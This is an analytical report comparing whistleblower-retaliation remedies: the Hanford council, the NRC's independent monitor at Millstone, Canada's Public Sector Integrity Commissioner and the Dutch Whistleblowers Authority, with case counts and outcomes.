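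In September 2005, more than eight years after the first layoffs, a jury awarded the 11 workers more than $4.7 million, as ISHN's *$4.7 million awarded to safety whistleblowers* (2005) reported. That averages about $430,000 per worker. Fluor appealed, and the case was still before the state's Supreme Court in 2008, when Justice Owens wrote the court's opinion.

The joint council existed when the layoffs began, and a sister company, Fluor Hanford, took part in it. But the appeals court does not mention the council in its account, so the case cannot count as a success or failure for the council. The case does show what a worker could face without mediation, and that reinstatement may last only a few months if nothing else at the workplace changes.

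### How good the council's record was

Nearly 100 employees contacted the first council, which took on 40 cases and resolved all of them. By 2013 the two councils together had received about 140 cases and accepted about half. They resolved every case they accepted, or about 50% of all cases received.

Brock argues that the council accepted the hard cases, which other channels were unlikely to settle. That may be right, but the council still chose them, and both sets of figures come from its own records. A case counted as "resolved" if the worker and the company both accepted the recommendation. Brock acknowledges that a few of these relationships later deteriorated, often after a change of management. An outside evaluator would need to find out what happened to the 70 or so workers whose cases the councils did not take, but no such study seems to exist.

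The financial case for the first council is stronger. Its cases cost an average of $62,000, while its final report put the minimum for most federal whistleblower cases at several hundred thousand dollars. The comparison favors the council because disputes that reach court are often the ones nobody could settle. But the council's total budget averaged only $360,000 a year, or about $72,000 per case over eight years. One Hanford manager who sued after raising safety concerns about a waste treatment plant settled for $4.1 million (King, 2015, *Hanford Whistleblower Moving On With Life After Settling For $4.1 Million*), enough to fund the council for 11 years.

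The companies did not always keep their promises. In its final report, the council complained that middle managers had sometimes revealed who had come forward and that legal reviews had caused needless delay. Six chief executives served in eight years, and the council had to win over each new one.

In March 2003 Fluor Hanford withdrew, preferring to spend the money on its own safety programmes, and the council closed. It returned about two years later under the new name, but it still could not keep contractors from retaliating against workers whose cases it did not handle. Washington River Protection Solutions, the company that adopted the recommendations on vapours, fired an environmental specialist, Shelly Doss, in 2011. Federal labor officials found that the dismissal was illegal retaliation and ordered the company to rehire Doss and pay more than $220,000, according to HeraldNet's *Hanford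 whistleblower settles with contractor*. Doss and the company later settled on undisclosed terms.

### The NRC's order at Millstone

In May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement on the *safety-conscious work environment*, in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. Managers in such a workplace review concerns promptly, rank them by their importance to safety, resolve them and tell the employees the outcome. The policy sets out what the NRC expects of its licensees, and a separate regulation forbids licensees to discriminate against workers who raise safety concerns.

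Millstone's three reactors had all stopped by the end of March 1996, one for refuelling and two because of faults in safety systems. The NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year about the site. The company, Northeast Nuclear Energy, had been studying the problem since 1991 and had repeatedly found, among other things, that managers tended to punish employees who raised concerns. It had not acted on its recommendations in a coordinated way.

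In June 1996 the NRC placed Millstone in a category of plants that could not restart without a vote of its commissioners. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996), issued on October 24, added that before restarting any reactor, the company had to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and begin carrying it out. The company also had to hire an outside organization to oversee the work.

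The NRC had to approve the monitor and its methods. Nobody on the monitor's team could have been directly involved in the activities they would oversee, and the team had free access to the site. The monitor had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least quarterly, so the company could not edit them first. The company had to answer every recommendation, and the oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied that the original problems were gone.

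The monitor could investigate alleged retaliation, but it was not a confidential adviser. If a worker brought it a safety concern, it had to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker would do neither, the monitor reported the concern to the NRC and could not withhold the worker's name.

### What the monitor measured

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants. The NRC interviewed the firm's team members by telephone, conditionally approved it in April 1997, and gave final approval in August after the firm and the company had certified the firm's financial independence.

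Little Harbor drew up a list of 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. It interviewed workers from every work group, 239 in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, and asked whether they were willing to raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to deal with them. It also read case files, watched meetings and investigated incidents. It then graded each attribute on a five-step scale from red, for a significant weakness, through three shades of yellow to green, for "world class". Red or the lowest yellow meant the site was not ready to restart.

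Little Harbor, the monitor, used the same scale to grade four tests that the company had written for itself. The tests were whether employees were willing to raise concerns, whether managers resolved them, whether the employee concerns programme worked, and whether managers dealt with parts of the site where people were afraid to speak. Although the tests came from a company under investigation, Little Harbor based its grades on its own 12 attributes and interviews.

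In *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, Callan (1998) gave the commissioners the NRC staff's assessment, including complaint counts. The percentages below are shares of all complaints, calculated from those counts.

| Complaints about Millstone, as of April 1998 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Substantiated, as a share of all those concerns | 53 (55%) | 109 (55%) |
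| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Substantiated, as a share of all those allegations | 14 (20%) | 10 (14%) |
| Substantiated, as a share of closed allegations | 28% | 20% |

The 74 allegations in 1997 were the most for any American nuclear power site that year. The NRC's staff did not treat this as a sign of failure, because the company was urging people to speak up and workers were taking far more concerns to the company than to the NRC. Little Harbor's interviews provided support for that reading that complaint counts alone could not. Of the employee concerns programme users it contacted, 88% said they would use the programme again.

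### Restart

Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations in its first year. By April 1998 the company had responded to all but four. The monitor fully accepted 43 of the responses, accepted 24 but wanted to keep watching the results, and was still evaluating 40.

It also investigated two disputes from the summer of 1997, when the company disciplined people connected with its training department and took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. The company later decided that its action against the contractors had been inappropriate and reversed it. It then set up an Executive Review Board to examine every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before it took effect. The board checked whether the action might be retaliation or might frighten other workers into silence. Few other offices that hear safety complaints can catch retaliation before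 it happens, though the board's members were the company's own managers.

NRC staff relied heavily on Little Harbor's work but also checked it. A team that visited in December 1997 and January 1998 found that the monitor had not formally tracked the company's responses to its recommendations and that its first quarterly report was too thin. Little Harbor corrected both problems.

On April 7, 1998, the monitor graded the company acceptable for restart on all four tests. In practice the company needed a good grade to restart, but the grade was not enough, because the commissioners also reviewed engineering and other matters before authorizing the restart of Unit 3 on June 15. The reactor started up in July.

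### Why the NRC lifted the order

The monitor, Little Harbor, stayed on after the restart. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) recommended ending the oversight requirement. Over seven months the company had kept up its performance with little help from the monitor, and allegations to the NRC had dropped substantially. But NRC staff still saw "some fragility" in the company's programmes, which faced a reorganization and a change of managers.

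Four of the five commissioners voted to lift the order, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (March 9, 1999). They relied partly on the company's promise to keep paying for outside audits. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, objected that the staff was counting on those audits while removing the only requirement for them. She wanted the audits written into a modified order or the company's licence until the reorganization was over and the NRC had decided whether Unit 2 could restart.

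I think Jackson was right. The company had ignored its own studies for five years when nobody could force it to act on them, and a licence condition would have been little burden if the company meant to keep its promise.

### What the NRC can do for a worker

The NRC can investigate a retaliation complaint, cite the employer for a violation and fine it. It can also demand changes to how a company treats its staff, as it did at Millstone. It cannot order the company to reinstate a worker or pay lost wages. A nuclear worker has to bring a claim before the Department of Labor to get those remedies.

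Even the NRC's own enforcement can come late. When the staff recommended lifting the Millstone order, its case over the two valve contractors was still pending after about 18 months, and the staff did not expect to issue a decision until after the commissioners voted.

The NRC had also mishandled complaints from Millstone. The group that reviewed the site's history made eight recommendations for improving the agency's work. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that some of its recent reforms might have prevented the problems if it had introduced them sooner. Two years later, its inspector general questioned how the agency had dealt with complaints about dismissals at Millstone in 1996. The NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced that Jackson had appointed an administrative law judge to lead a new review. By then, the workers had been out of their jobs for more than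 two years.

### Incentives, cost and capture

Hanford's contractors joined the council because they expected mediation to be cheaper and quieter than a lawsuit. That incentive depended on workers being able to bring a credible lawsuit. Brock accepts that cooperative methods would probably not persuade employers to take part without legal rights or a threat of enforcement. The incentive was also weak enough that one company ended the first council after deciding it had better uses for its money.

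Millstone's owner had no such choice, since it could not sell power from a reactor that the NRC would not let it start. This pressure achieved in about 15 months what five years of internal studies had not. But it affected how the company treated staff in general, and it gave individual workers no rights. It also weakened once the reactor was running. A regulator can rarely use this threat against a plant that is operating normally, and Millstone's reactors were already shut when the NRC issued its order.

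The Millstone approach cost much more. The company's employee concerns programme grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25, in addition to the monitor, and Little Harbor described the resources as extraordinary. A small company could not have afforded this, whereas several contractors shared the cost of the Hanford council.

Both arrangements left room for the employer to gain too much influence. At Hanford, the company's representatives could block any recommendation, and confidentiality kept outsiders from seeing what the advocates had given up to reach agreement. The charter did require the parties to report violations of law, so the council could not conceal them. The worker could also reject the council's proposal and sue, which limited how unfavorable that proposal could be.

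At Millstone, the company chose and paid its monitor, Little Harbor. The contract barred Little Harbor from working for the company for 12 months after the order ended, so that it wouldn't write favorable reports in the hope of future work. In December 1998 the company proposed dropping this ban so that it could keep using Little Harbor for voluntary audits. The NRC's staff agreed, noting that the firm had been suitably critical for 20 months and that local residents wanted it to stay. Those were good reasons to trust Little Harbor, but the next monitor in the same position would know that the ban might be negotiable.

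### Both arrangements today

No monitor has had a binding mandate under the Millstone order since 1999. Brock's 2013 article appears to be the last detailed public account of the Hanford council, and it is unclear whether the council still takes cases.

The Department of Energy's employee concerns programme is open to the staff of Hanford contractors and subcontractors, according to DOE Hanford's *Employee Concerns Program*. DOE Hanford also says that a contractor can, with approval, adopt the department's procedure as its own. Workers who want help from outside the government and the companies can go to Hanford Challenge, an advocacy group that a whistleblower lawyer founded in 2007. Its representative told OPB (2024) that workers typically come to the group after raising a concern internally and being "shunned, ignored or retaliated against". Because the group mostly meets people whom the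 internal channels have failed, its experience cannot show how often those channels work.

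## Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner

The Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, an independent agent of Parliament, decides which complaints of reprisal (the Canadian law's word for retaliation) a tribunal may hear. A complaint the commissioner rejects normally ends there, whereas a US civil servant can still go to a tribunal if the Office of Special Counsel rejects a retaliation complaint. By March 2026 the commissioner's office had received 848 complaints and referred 11 to the tribunal, which had never found that a reprisal took place.

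### What the law covers

The Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act came into force in April 2007. It lets federal public servants report wrongdoing to a supervisor, to a designated officer in their organization or directly to the commissioner. Wrongdoing includes creating a "substantial and specific danger" to people's life, health or safety, or to the environment, so the Act covers many safety reports.

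The Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act (PSDPA) applies to 141 organizations, including most departments, state-owned companies and the federal police. It does not cover the armed forces or two intelligence agencies, according to the PSDPA Review Task Force's *Strengthening Whistleblower Protection*, a review the government commissioned in 2022. Contractors and members of the public may also report wrongdoing to the commissioner, but only current and former public servants can use the reprisal procedure.

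When the commissioner finds wrongdoing, the office publishes a report to Parliament with recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. In March 2024 the present commissioner, Harriet Solloway, reported that managers in the federal prison service had responded too slowly to a leak of millions of litres of chemically treated water into soil near an aquifer and salmon habitats. Solloway recommended an independent environmental assessment, but the prison service replied that it had already done enough.

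In June 2025 Solloway took the matter to the responsible minister, which no commissioner had done before, according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *2025–26 Annual Report* (2026). The prison service delivered a new assessment in March 2026. It detected the two chemicals at issue but found no link to the leak. Solloway had to press for two years to get the assessment, which is longer than most dismissed workers can go without a salary.

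### From complaint to order

A reprisal complaint can fail at any of six stages. The rules below come from the task force's account and the Government of Canada's *Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act* (2005).

1. **Complaint.** The public servant has 60 days to complain, counted from when they knew or should have known of the reprisal, though the commissioner can extend this. They must have made a protected disclosure or taken part in an investigation under the Act. They cannot pursue the same complaint elsewhere at the same time.
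2. **Admission.** The commissioner has 15 days to decide whether to investigate.
3. **Investigation.** An investigator interviews witnesses and reads documents, but the Act bars the office from obtaining information from outside the public sector. The office aims to finish within a year.
4. **Conciliation.** The investigator may recommend bringing in a conciliator. The complainant and an official with authority to carry out the remedy must both agree to any settlement. If the commissioner approves it, the complaint ends, and either side can ask the Federal Court to make the settlement enforceable.
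5. **Referral.** The commissioner may apply to the tribunal after considering, among other things, whether there are reasonable grounds to believe a reprisal occurred and whether a hearing is in the public interest. If the commissioner thinks an application is not warranted, the complaint must fail.
6. **Order.** The tribunal, whose members are all judges, decides whether there was a reprisal. It can reinstate the worker, compensate lost wages, cancel disciplinary action and award up to $10,000 for pain and suffering. It can order discipline for the person responsible only if the commissioner has asked for it.

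The totals below combine figures up to March 2024 from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *PSIC Annual Operational Statistics 2007–24* (2024) with figures from the Office's next two annual reports.

| Stage | Number, April 2007 to March 2026 | Share of complaints received |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 848 | 100% |
| Investigations launched | At least 182 | 21% |
| Settled through conciliation | 40 | 4.7% |
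| Referred to the tribunal | 11 | 1.3% |
| Decided on the merits | 2 | 0.2% |
| Remedy ordered | 0 | 0% |

The number of investigations is a minimum because the latest report counts only those that were launched during the year and were still open when it ended.

More complaints are eliminated at the admission stage than at any other, but investigation eliminates many too. At least 145 investigations had ended by March 2026. Of these, 40 ended in a settlement and 11 in a referral, so about two-thirds produced neither.

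The Public Servants Disclosure Protection Tribunal's *Case details* lists two recent cases that settled after a referral, one against the Department of National Defence and one against Transport Canada. Adding them to the 40 conciliated cases gives at least 42 settlements, or 5% of all complaints. Excluding the 58 complaints still awaiting an admission decision or under investigation raises the figure only to 5.3%.

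This 5% is the best available estimate of how many complaints reach a remedy. The office does not publish what complainants received, so some settlements may have been worth very little. But public servants can also file a grievance, and some of those the commissioner turned away may have won that way.

A complainant can ask the Federal Court to review a rejection. The court considers whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable, fair and within the law. It does not decide whether the employer retaliated, so a complainant who wins the review still has no remedy for the reprisal.

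### The two cases the tribunal decided

The office's list of *Referrals to the Tribunal* includes complaints against Transport Canada, the state nuclear company Atomic Energy of Canada and the operator of a bridge on the US border. None of these reached a decision on the merits. The tribunal has decided only two cases on the merits, *Dunn v. Indigenous and Northern Affairs Canada and Lecompte* (2017) and *Agnaou v. Public Prosecution Service of Canada et al* (2019), and both complainants lost.

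Yacine Agnaou argued that emails sent to supervisors in April 2009 were a protected disclosure, and filed a reprisal complaint in January 2013. The commissioner referred the case in 2017. In November 2019, almost seven years after the complaint, the judge found that Agnaou had not shown any reprisal, according to Fasken (2019), a law firm that defended one of the officials involved.

The Act requires the tribunal to work as informally and quickly as fairness allows. The task force heard that one case had taken 833 days and another 580, not counting the time the commissioner had already spent on them. The commissioner can pay up to $1,500 for legal advice, or up to $3,000 in exceptional cases. At the Ontario rates the task force cited, $1,500 buys about eight hours with the most junior lawyer and less than four with a senior one.

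### The audit of the first commissioner

Christiane Ouimet ran the office in its early years. Under the Act, public servants can take disclosures about the commissioner's office to the Auditor General, who then has the commissioner's investigative powers. Auditor General Sheila Fraser told a House of Commons committee that her office had received three complaints about Ouimet between November 2008 and July 2009. Fraser examined Ouimet's conduct and how she carried out her duties. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2010) released the results on December 9, 2010, seven weeks after Ouimet retired.

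The office received 114 disclosures and 42 reprisal complaints in its first two years but conducted only three formal investigations, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Whistle blown on whistleblower protector*, which reported on the audit. That is 2% of the 156 cases. The office's later statistics show five investigations launched in those two years, which would still be only 3%. Another 72 cases arrived in the third year.

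With so few investigations, the office had found no wrongdoing in any of the 242 disclosures it had received by March 2011, according to the same statistics. It had also received 83 reprisal complaints and had not settled or referred any of them.

Fraser found that Ouimet had failed to do her job and had berated employees, according to the magazine's second article, *Former commissioner's behaviour 'unacceptable for a public servant'*. Ouimet later answered questions about the audit under oath before the House of Commons committee.

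The audit is stronger evidence of neglect than a low investigation rate, because Fraser had the legal power to investigate what was behind the figures. A low rate alone would not prove neglect, since many early complaints may have fallen outside a new and unfamiliar law. Under the Act, the office's own staff can report wrongdoing in the office to the Auditor General, who still has no power to investigate reprisals against them. The task force recommended adding that power.

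### Later commissioners

The office became more active after the audit. In fiscal year 2011–12 it launched 15 reprisal investigations, compared with ten in the previous four years combined. It also made its first finding of wrongdoing and its first three referrals, but it made only eight more referrals over the next 14 years.

Settlements have increased recently. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) records four, and there were 11 in 2025–26, the most ever. Those two years account for 15 of the 40 conciliated cases. In 2025–26 the office also completed nine reprisal investigations but made no applications to the tribunal.

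Complaints have also risen, from 49 in 2022–23 to 143 in 2025–26. Solloway believes that more public servants now know about the office and trust it. To cope, the office cut its process for analysing new complaints from six steps to three. At the end of March 2026 it had 37 reprisal investigations open, 22 of which had begun before April 2025 and so had missed the one-year target.

### Why so few cases reach the tribunal

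Critics blame the commissioner's control over referrals. In February 2026, the International Justice and Human Rights Clinic told the United Nations Human Rights Committee in *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2026) that this "procedural gatekeeping" kept most complainants from an independent hearing. The clinic counted 651 complaints up to January 2026, but the office had already recorded 652 by September 2024. The outdated total gives a referral rate of 1.7%, slightly higher than the 1.3% from the full figures.

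The clinic also argues that employers have a strong incentive to delay, because workers get no interim relief and few can afford years of litigation. The Centre for Free Expression's *Will Carney choose to fix Poilievre’s dysfunctional 2007 whistleblower ‘protection’ law?* (2026) argues that the Act protects senior officials from embarrassment and leaves whistleblowers exposed.

The office replies that it has to apply the legal thresholds in the Act. It can refer a case only if its investigation finds reasonable grounds to believe that a reprisal occurred. This requirement explains why some cases are not referred, but it is a lower standard than "more likely than not", which the commissioner has to meet to find wrongdoing. The office's annual figures do not separate investigations that failed the reasonable-grounds test from those that ended for other reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether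 the office applies the test too strictly.

Solloway also prefers conciliation. The commissioner told members of Parliament that a settlement that suits the complainant is "always preferable to an imposed solution that has to go to tribunal", according to openparliament.ca. That is often true for a worker who needs money or a transfer soon. But what an employer will agree to depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail, and a department that checks the tribunal's record will see that it has never lost there. Referring a few more cases to the tribunal might therefore improve the settlements too.

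The office's other explanation is a lack of money. It asked for about $7.8 million in extra funding in 2025 and received about $1.1 million. In January 2026 it asked for enough to hire 58 more people. It had already cut staff training and limited investigators' travel outside the Ottawa area. Solloway told a parliamentary committee (House of Commons, 2025) that the office had nearly 300 active files, including about 66 investigations.

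Lack of money is a good explanation for the present delays but not for the low long-term referral rate, which predates the surge in cases that began in 2023. By March 2022 the office had received 505 reprisal complaints, an average of fewer than three a month, and had referred only eight of them (1.6%).

The funding process also weakens the office's independence. The office submits its budget requests to the President of the Treasury Board, the minister who oversees spending and personnel policy in the departments the commissioner investigates. Solloway has suggested that the Speakers of the two houses of Parliament approve the budget instead, and that the minister be required to include it unchanged in the government's spending plans.

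### Attempts to change the law

A House of Commons committee reviewed the Act in 2017 and called for substantial amendments. Among other things, it wanted to drop the requirement that disclosures be made in "good faith", provide make-whole remedies and widen the commissioner's power to gather evidence. The government adopted several of the committee's administrative proposals but did not amend the Act in response. A private member's bill, C-290, would have spelled out more kinds of reprisal, but it died when an election was called in March 2025.

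The task force, whose report is dated November 2025, received 57 written submissions and analysed survey responses from 3,501 public servants. The survey was open to anyone who wished to answer, so it cannot show how common reprisals are across the public service. The members still thought the number of respondents who had experienced or witnessed reprisal was hard to reconcile with the fact that the tribunal had never found that a reprisal had occurred.

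Supporters of letting complainants go straight to the tribunal thought it would be faster. Opponents said workers would have to pay for their own cases and would lack the evidence an investigator can obtain. They also said the tribunal, which has no investigators, could not handle the extra work. These objections apply mainly to skipping the investigation and are much weaker against the clinic's proposal to let complainants appeal to the tribunal after the commissioner has turned them down.

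The task force's majority favored abolishing the tribunal. Under its proposal, the commissioner would decide whether a reprisal had occurred and could issue interim orders to protect the worker during the investigation, but could only recommend a final remedy. The majority thought one office should not both investigate a case and issue binding orders.

Workers would gain from the interim orders but lose the tribunal, the only body under the Act that can order reinstatement. A department could reject the commissioner's recommendation, as the prison service at first did. The Centre for Free Expression welcomed the report overall but said that scrapping the tribunal would not give whistleblowers the fair and timely hearing they now lack.

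The task force also recommended changing the burden of proof, whether or not the tribunal is kept. Once the commissioner had found reasonable grounds to believe that a reprisal had occurred, the employer would have to prove that it had not. The American contributing-factor test also shifts the burden to the employer partway through the case, but here the shift would depend on the commissioner's finding, so it would not help a worker whose complaint failed at admission.

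Neither direct access to the tribunal nor the new burden of proof had become law by mid-June 2026. The section that lets only the commissioner apply to the tribunal has not changed since April 2007, according to the version history in the Government of Canada's *Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act* (2007). CKOM reported that when the task force's report came out, Treasury Board staff had no immediate comment on whether the government would adopt its recommendations.

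## The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority

The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority (Huis voor Klokkenluiders, or "House for Whistleblowers") covers private companies as well as public bodies. A factory worker can get confidential advice from it before reporting a danger, and can later ask a different department to investigate the employer. Unlike Canada's commissioner, the Authority does not control who may take a retaliation claim to a judge. Its investigators can find that an employer retaliated, but they cannot order a remedy.

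### A wall between advice and investigation

The authority opened on July 1, 2016, four years after members of parliament first proposed it. They had wanted to attach it to the National Ombudsman, the country's classical ombudsman. The Senate thought the constitution did not allow this, partly because the new office would also deal with private companies. Parliament therefore made it an independent public body. The interior minister nominates its board members and funds it, but cannot set its policy or ask about its cases.

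*Advies voor een herstart van het Huis voor klokkenluiders* (Ruys, 2017), an outside review, traces the history of the separation between advice and investigation at the authority. The first bill did not separate them. Its sponsors argued that advisers need to know what the investigators can take on, and that two separate institutes would fight over cases. The Senate insisted on a legal distinction, so the final law created an advice department and an investigation department, with separate board members for each. The chair is responsible for the whole office but has no power over individual cases.

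A worker may tell an adviser about weak points in the evidence, or admit to having copied documents without permission. Few workers would be so open if an investigator could read the adviser's notes. The employer, in turn, worries that an investigator will favor a complainant whom a colleague has coached. An organizational ombudsman avoids part of this problem by staying neutral, but the authority's advisers are there to help the worker.

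The National Ombudsman told Ruys that it had no trouble combining advice with investigation, as long as people knew what to expect. However, the Ombudsman's advice is mostly about solving a problem informally or finding the right complaints office. By late 2017, the Whistleblowers Authority's advisers were giving intensive support in 34 cases, and at times spoke to those whistleblowers at least once a week.

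### The failed start

The government merged three existing organizations into the authority after about four months of preparation, and many of their staff had not wanted to move. In 2016, 532 people contacted the advice department, twice as many as expected.

The investigation department had received 28 requests by the autumn of 2017 and had not completed any investigation with a report. It had rejected 14 requests, was still assessing seven and investigating the other seven.

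Ruys found that the wall between advisers and investigators, which the law required for individual cases, had come to dominate an organization with only about 20 full-time posts. Advisers thought the investigators applied the admission criteria too legalistically and overlooked how much stronger employers were. The investigators worried about proving their independence to employers. Advisers were helping workers write objections to decisions made by the advisers' own colleagues, and some whistleblowers heard conflicting opinions from the two departments. The wall had not prevented distrust and had made it harder for staff to settle their differences.

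Ruys recommended keeping the wall for decisions on individual cases and removing it elsewhere. Advisers and investigators would discuss a possible investigation together, with the worker's consent, before the investigators decided alone. They would also take the worker's weaker position into account. This might reassure workers, but it could give employers more reason to doubt the office's impartiality.

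He also called on every board member to resign. The whole board left on January 8, 2018, and the minister appointed an interim board of two, according to a progress report by Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2018). Wilbert Tomesen became permanent chair that July, the interior minister, Ollongren (2018), told parliament.

The authority published its first investigation report on May 1, 2019, almost three years after it opened. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member complained that the interim board had never really carried out the restart and that the office was doing no investigations. In March 2020, members asked again about the wall between the authority's departments. Van Mil and Reijerman (2020), in *Bijlage bij evaluatie Wet Huis voor klokkenluiders*, compared this separation with arrangements at other public organizations. The authority still has separate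 departments, each with its own board member.

### The EU directive and the 2023 law

The European Union adopted its Whistleblower Directive in October 2019. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product, transport and nuclear safety, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The employer or outside authority that receives a report has seven days to acknowledge it and normally three months to tell the worker what has happened. An outside authority may take six months if the case justifies it.

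Member states had until December 17, 2021, to put these rules into national law. The Dutch law took effect on February 18, 2023, 14 months late. It also covers some dangers that involve no breach of EU law. The authority's investigation protocol, printed in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2024), includes dangers to public health, people's safety and the environment. The matter must affect more than the worker's personal interests, and it must form a pattern, be serious or be extensive.

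According to a government summary on wetbeschermingklokkenluiders.nl (2023), workers no longer have to report internally before going to an outside authority. Freelancers, agency workers and interns have protection too. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting procedure that meets stricter rules, and the worker's identity must remain secret.

The law also shifts the burden of proof. Under the directive, if a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds. The worker initially has less to prove than under the American contributing-factor test, but the employer's defence also has to meet a lower standard of proof.

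The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed the reversed burden of proof on February 7, 2025, according to the authority's annual report, Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Transparency International Nederland's *National paper assessing the Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) lists the reversed burden and direct reporting to outside authorities as the ways the law expanded protection.

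Workers can still lose at the first step, because judges disagree about what counts as a report. Some have required workers to follow the employer's formal procedure, while others have accepted an email. The authority advises workers to make their reports recognizable and provable. It regularly hears from people who told a manager about a problem without calling it a report, and whose employer ignored the problem and then began to treat them badly.

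### From advice to a court judgment

Suppose a technician at a chemical plant discovers that the company has been signing off pressure valve tests it never did. The technician calls the authority, and an adviser explains how to word a report and where to send it. Asking for advice does not legally count as reporting, so the technician also writes to the company.

If a dispute develops, the adviser can arrange talks with the employer, which often lead to a better severance agreement or an explanation of what the employer did about the report. Simply contacting the employer can also be enough. An employee at one school reported that its chemistry classroom broke fire-safety rules, and the school followed the rules only after the authority contacted it.

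The technician could next ask the investigation department to look into the valves. The department is a last resort for wrongdoing, because the law allows eight other authorities to receive reports, including the nuclear regulator and the food safety authority. The investigators first check whether the request meets the legal criteria. They do not contact the company at this stage, because that could expose the technician to retaliation over a request they might reject.

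If the company then fires the technician, the technician can make a second request, for an investigation into whether this was retaliation. None of the other eight authorities can investigate that. The investigators publish their findings and may make recommendations, but the technician has to sue the company to get a remedy, as the legal study *Juridisch vooronderzoek naar enkele toezichts- en handhavingsbepalingen uit de Wet bescherming klokkenluiders* notes.

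| Step | Effect on the employer |
|---|---|
| Advice to the worker | None; the employer need not know |
| Talks arranged by the authority | Binding only if both sides sign an agreement |
| The worker's report | The employer must not retaliate or reveal who made it |
| Decision whether to investigate | None |
| Findings and recommendations | Not binding |
| Court judgment | Binding |

The authority cannot suspend a dismissal, although Slovakia, which is bound by the same directive, has given an office that power. When a court is already considering the alleged retaliation, the authority's investigators often wait for its ruling, so a worker who hoped to use their findings as evidence may get the judgment first.

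### Many requests for advice, few investigations

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests for advice | 369 | 467 | 697 |
| New requests for an investigation | 28 | 28 | 93 |
| Investigations under way during the year | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Investigations completed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Completed investigations that covered retaliation | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The authority had 31 permanent posts and a budget of about €6 million in 2025. It mainly gives advice and occasionally investigates. The only investigation it completed that year was a short one into how a ministry used seconded staff. Its annual report does not give the number of retaliation findings, but the table shows that the authority made at most four in three years.

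The Authority assessed 43 requests for an investigation in depth in 2025, and none of them led to one. Some people had no working relationship with the organization they complained about, and others had an individual employment dispute. By 2017, seven of the 21 requests decided had passed, and advisers were already calling the criteria too strict. The newer requests may well have been weaker, since their number had more than tripled in a year. But a worker who asks for an investigation now will probably be refused.

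Delays are common at every stage. The law allows six weeks for the admission decision and one year for the investigation, but a minister told the Tweede Kamer that these were targets and that the authority regularly missed them. In one early case, described in a report by Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the investigators accepted a request in November 2016 and published nothing until May 2019, at least 29 months later. Four investigations that began in late 2024 were still open at the end of 2025. People now also wait for advice. The authority aims to call them within five days, but the wait reached six weeks in the summer of 2025 before falling to an average of three weeks.

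The authority's best-known statistic is that 88% of whistleblowers who come to it suffer some form of retaliation. This figure comes from the 41 whistleblower cases that its advisers closed in 2025, so it represents about 36 people. It is based on what whistleblowers experienced, not on what investigators established. A quarter of the 41 lost their jobs. People whose employers respond well to a report have little reason to contact the authority, so the figure does not measure how risky it is to report a problem in the Netherlands.

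Of the same 41 cases, about 15 closed because the problem had been at least partly solved, and in another 15 the advisers could do nothing more. Two people gave up because of the strain, and nine broke off contact without giving a reason.

### A production worker's case

In July 2024, Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2024) published its findings on a packaging company. A production worker there had raised a concern about how the company graded pay, first in conversation with his manager and then in writing through the internal reporting channel. The investigators examined an employment contract the company had offered him, its messages about the offer, its handling of his report and its withdrawal of the contract.

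They concluded that he had reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing that mattered to the public and had reported it correctly. They counted both the conversation and the letter as reports, which is more generous than some courts have been. They also found that the company had retaliated against him in three ways, one of which concerned the contract offer.

The authority issued an official finding in the worker's favor, but it could not restore his contract or award him money. He needed the company's agreement or a court judgment for those. The investigators judged his reports under the law that applied before February 2023, which suggests that he waited more than 16 months for the finding.

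The case did not concern safety, but a worker who had reported a faulty machine would have faced the same limits. Security Management's *Klokkenluider woningcorporatie benadeeld als gevolg van melden misstanden* reported that the authority made a similar finding for the chair of a housing association's supervisory board, who had questioned the director's use of a company credit card. But Gemeente.nu's *Ontslagen beleidsmedewerker geen klokkenluider* reported that the investigators found no causal link between a municipal policy officer's reports of illegal soil dumping and the officer's dismissal.

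### A power to fine that is not in force

When parliament passed the 2023 law, it added an amendment that would let the authority penalize employers for retaliating or for lacking a proper reporting procedure. The government did not bring those articles into force with the rest of the law, according to *Voorstel voor een juridisch vooronderzoek naar enkele bepalingen uit de Wet bescherming* (2023).

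The interior minister explained why in a July 2025 letter, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The research firm Pro Facto had found that the amendment described the offences too vaguely and set no maximum fine. The amendment would also have let the authority punish employers for ignoring non-binding recommendations. It gave the power to punish to the investigation department, an arrangement Pro Facto considered legally untenable, and its wording left no room to put the power elsewhere in the office.

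The minister promised a new bill that would at first cover only reporting procedures, employers' duty to inform staff about them, and the protection of workers' identities. The government would delay fines for retaliation until it had seen whether free legal help made them unnecessary.

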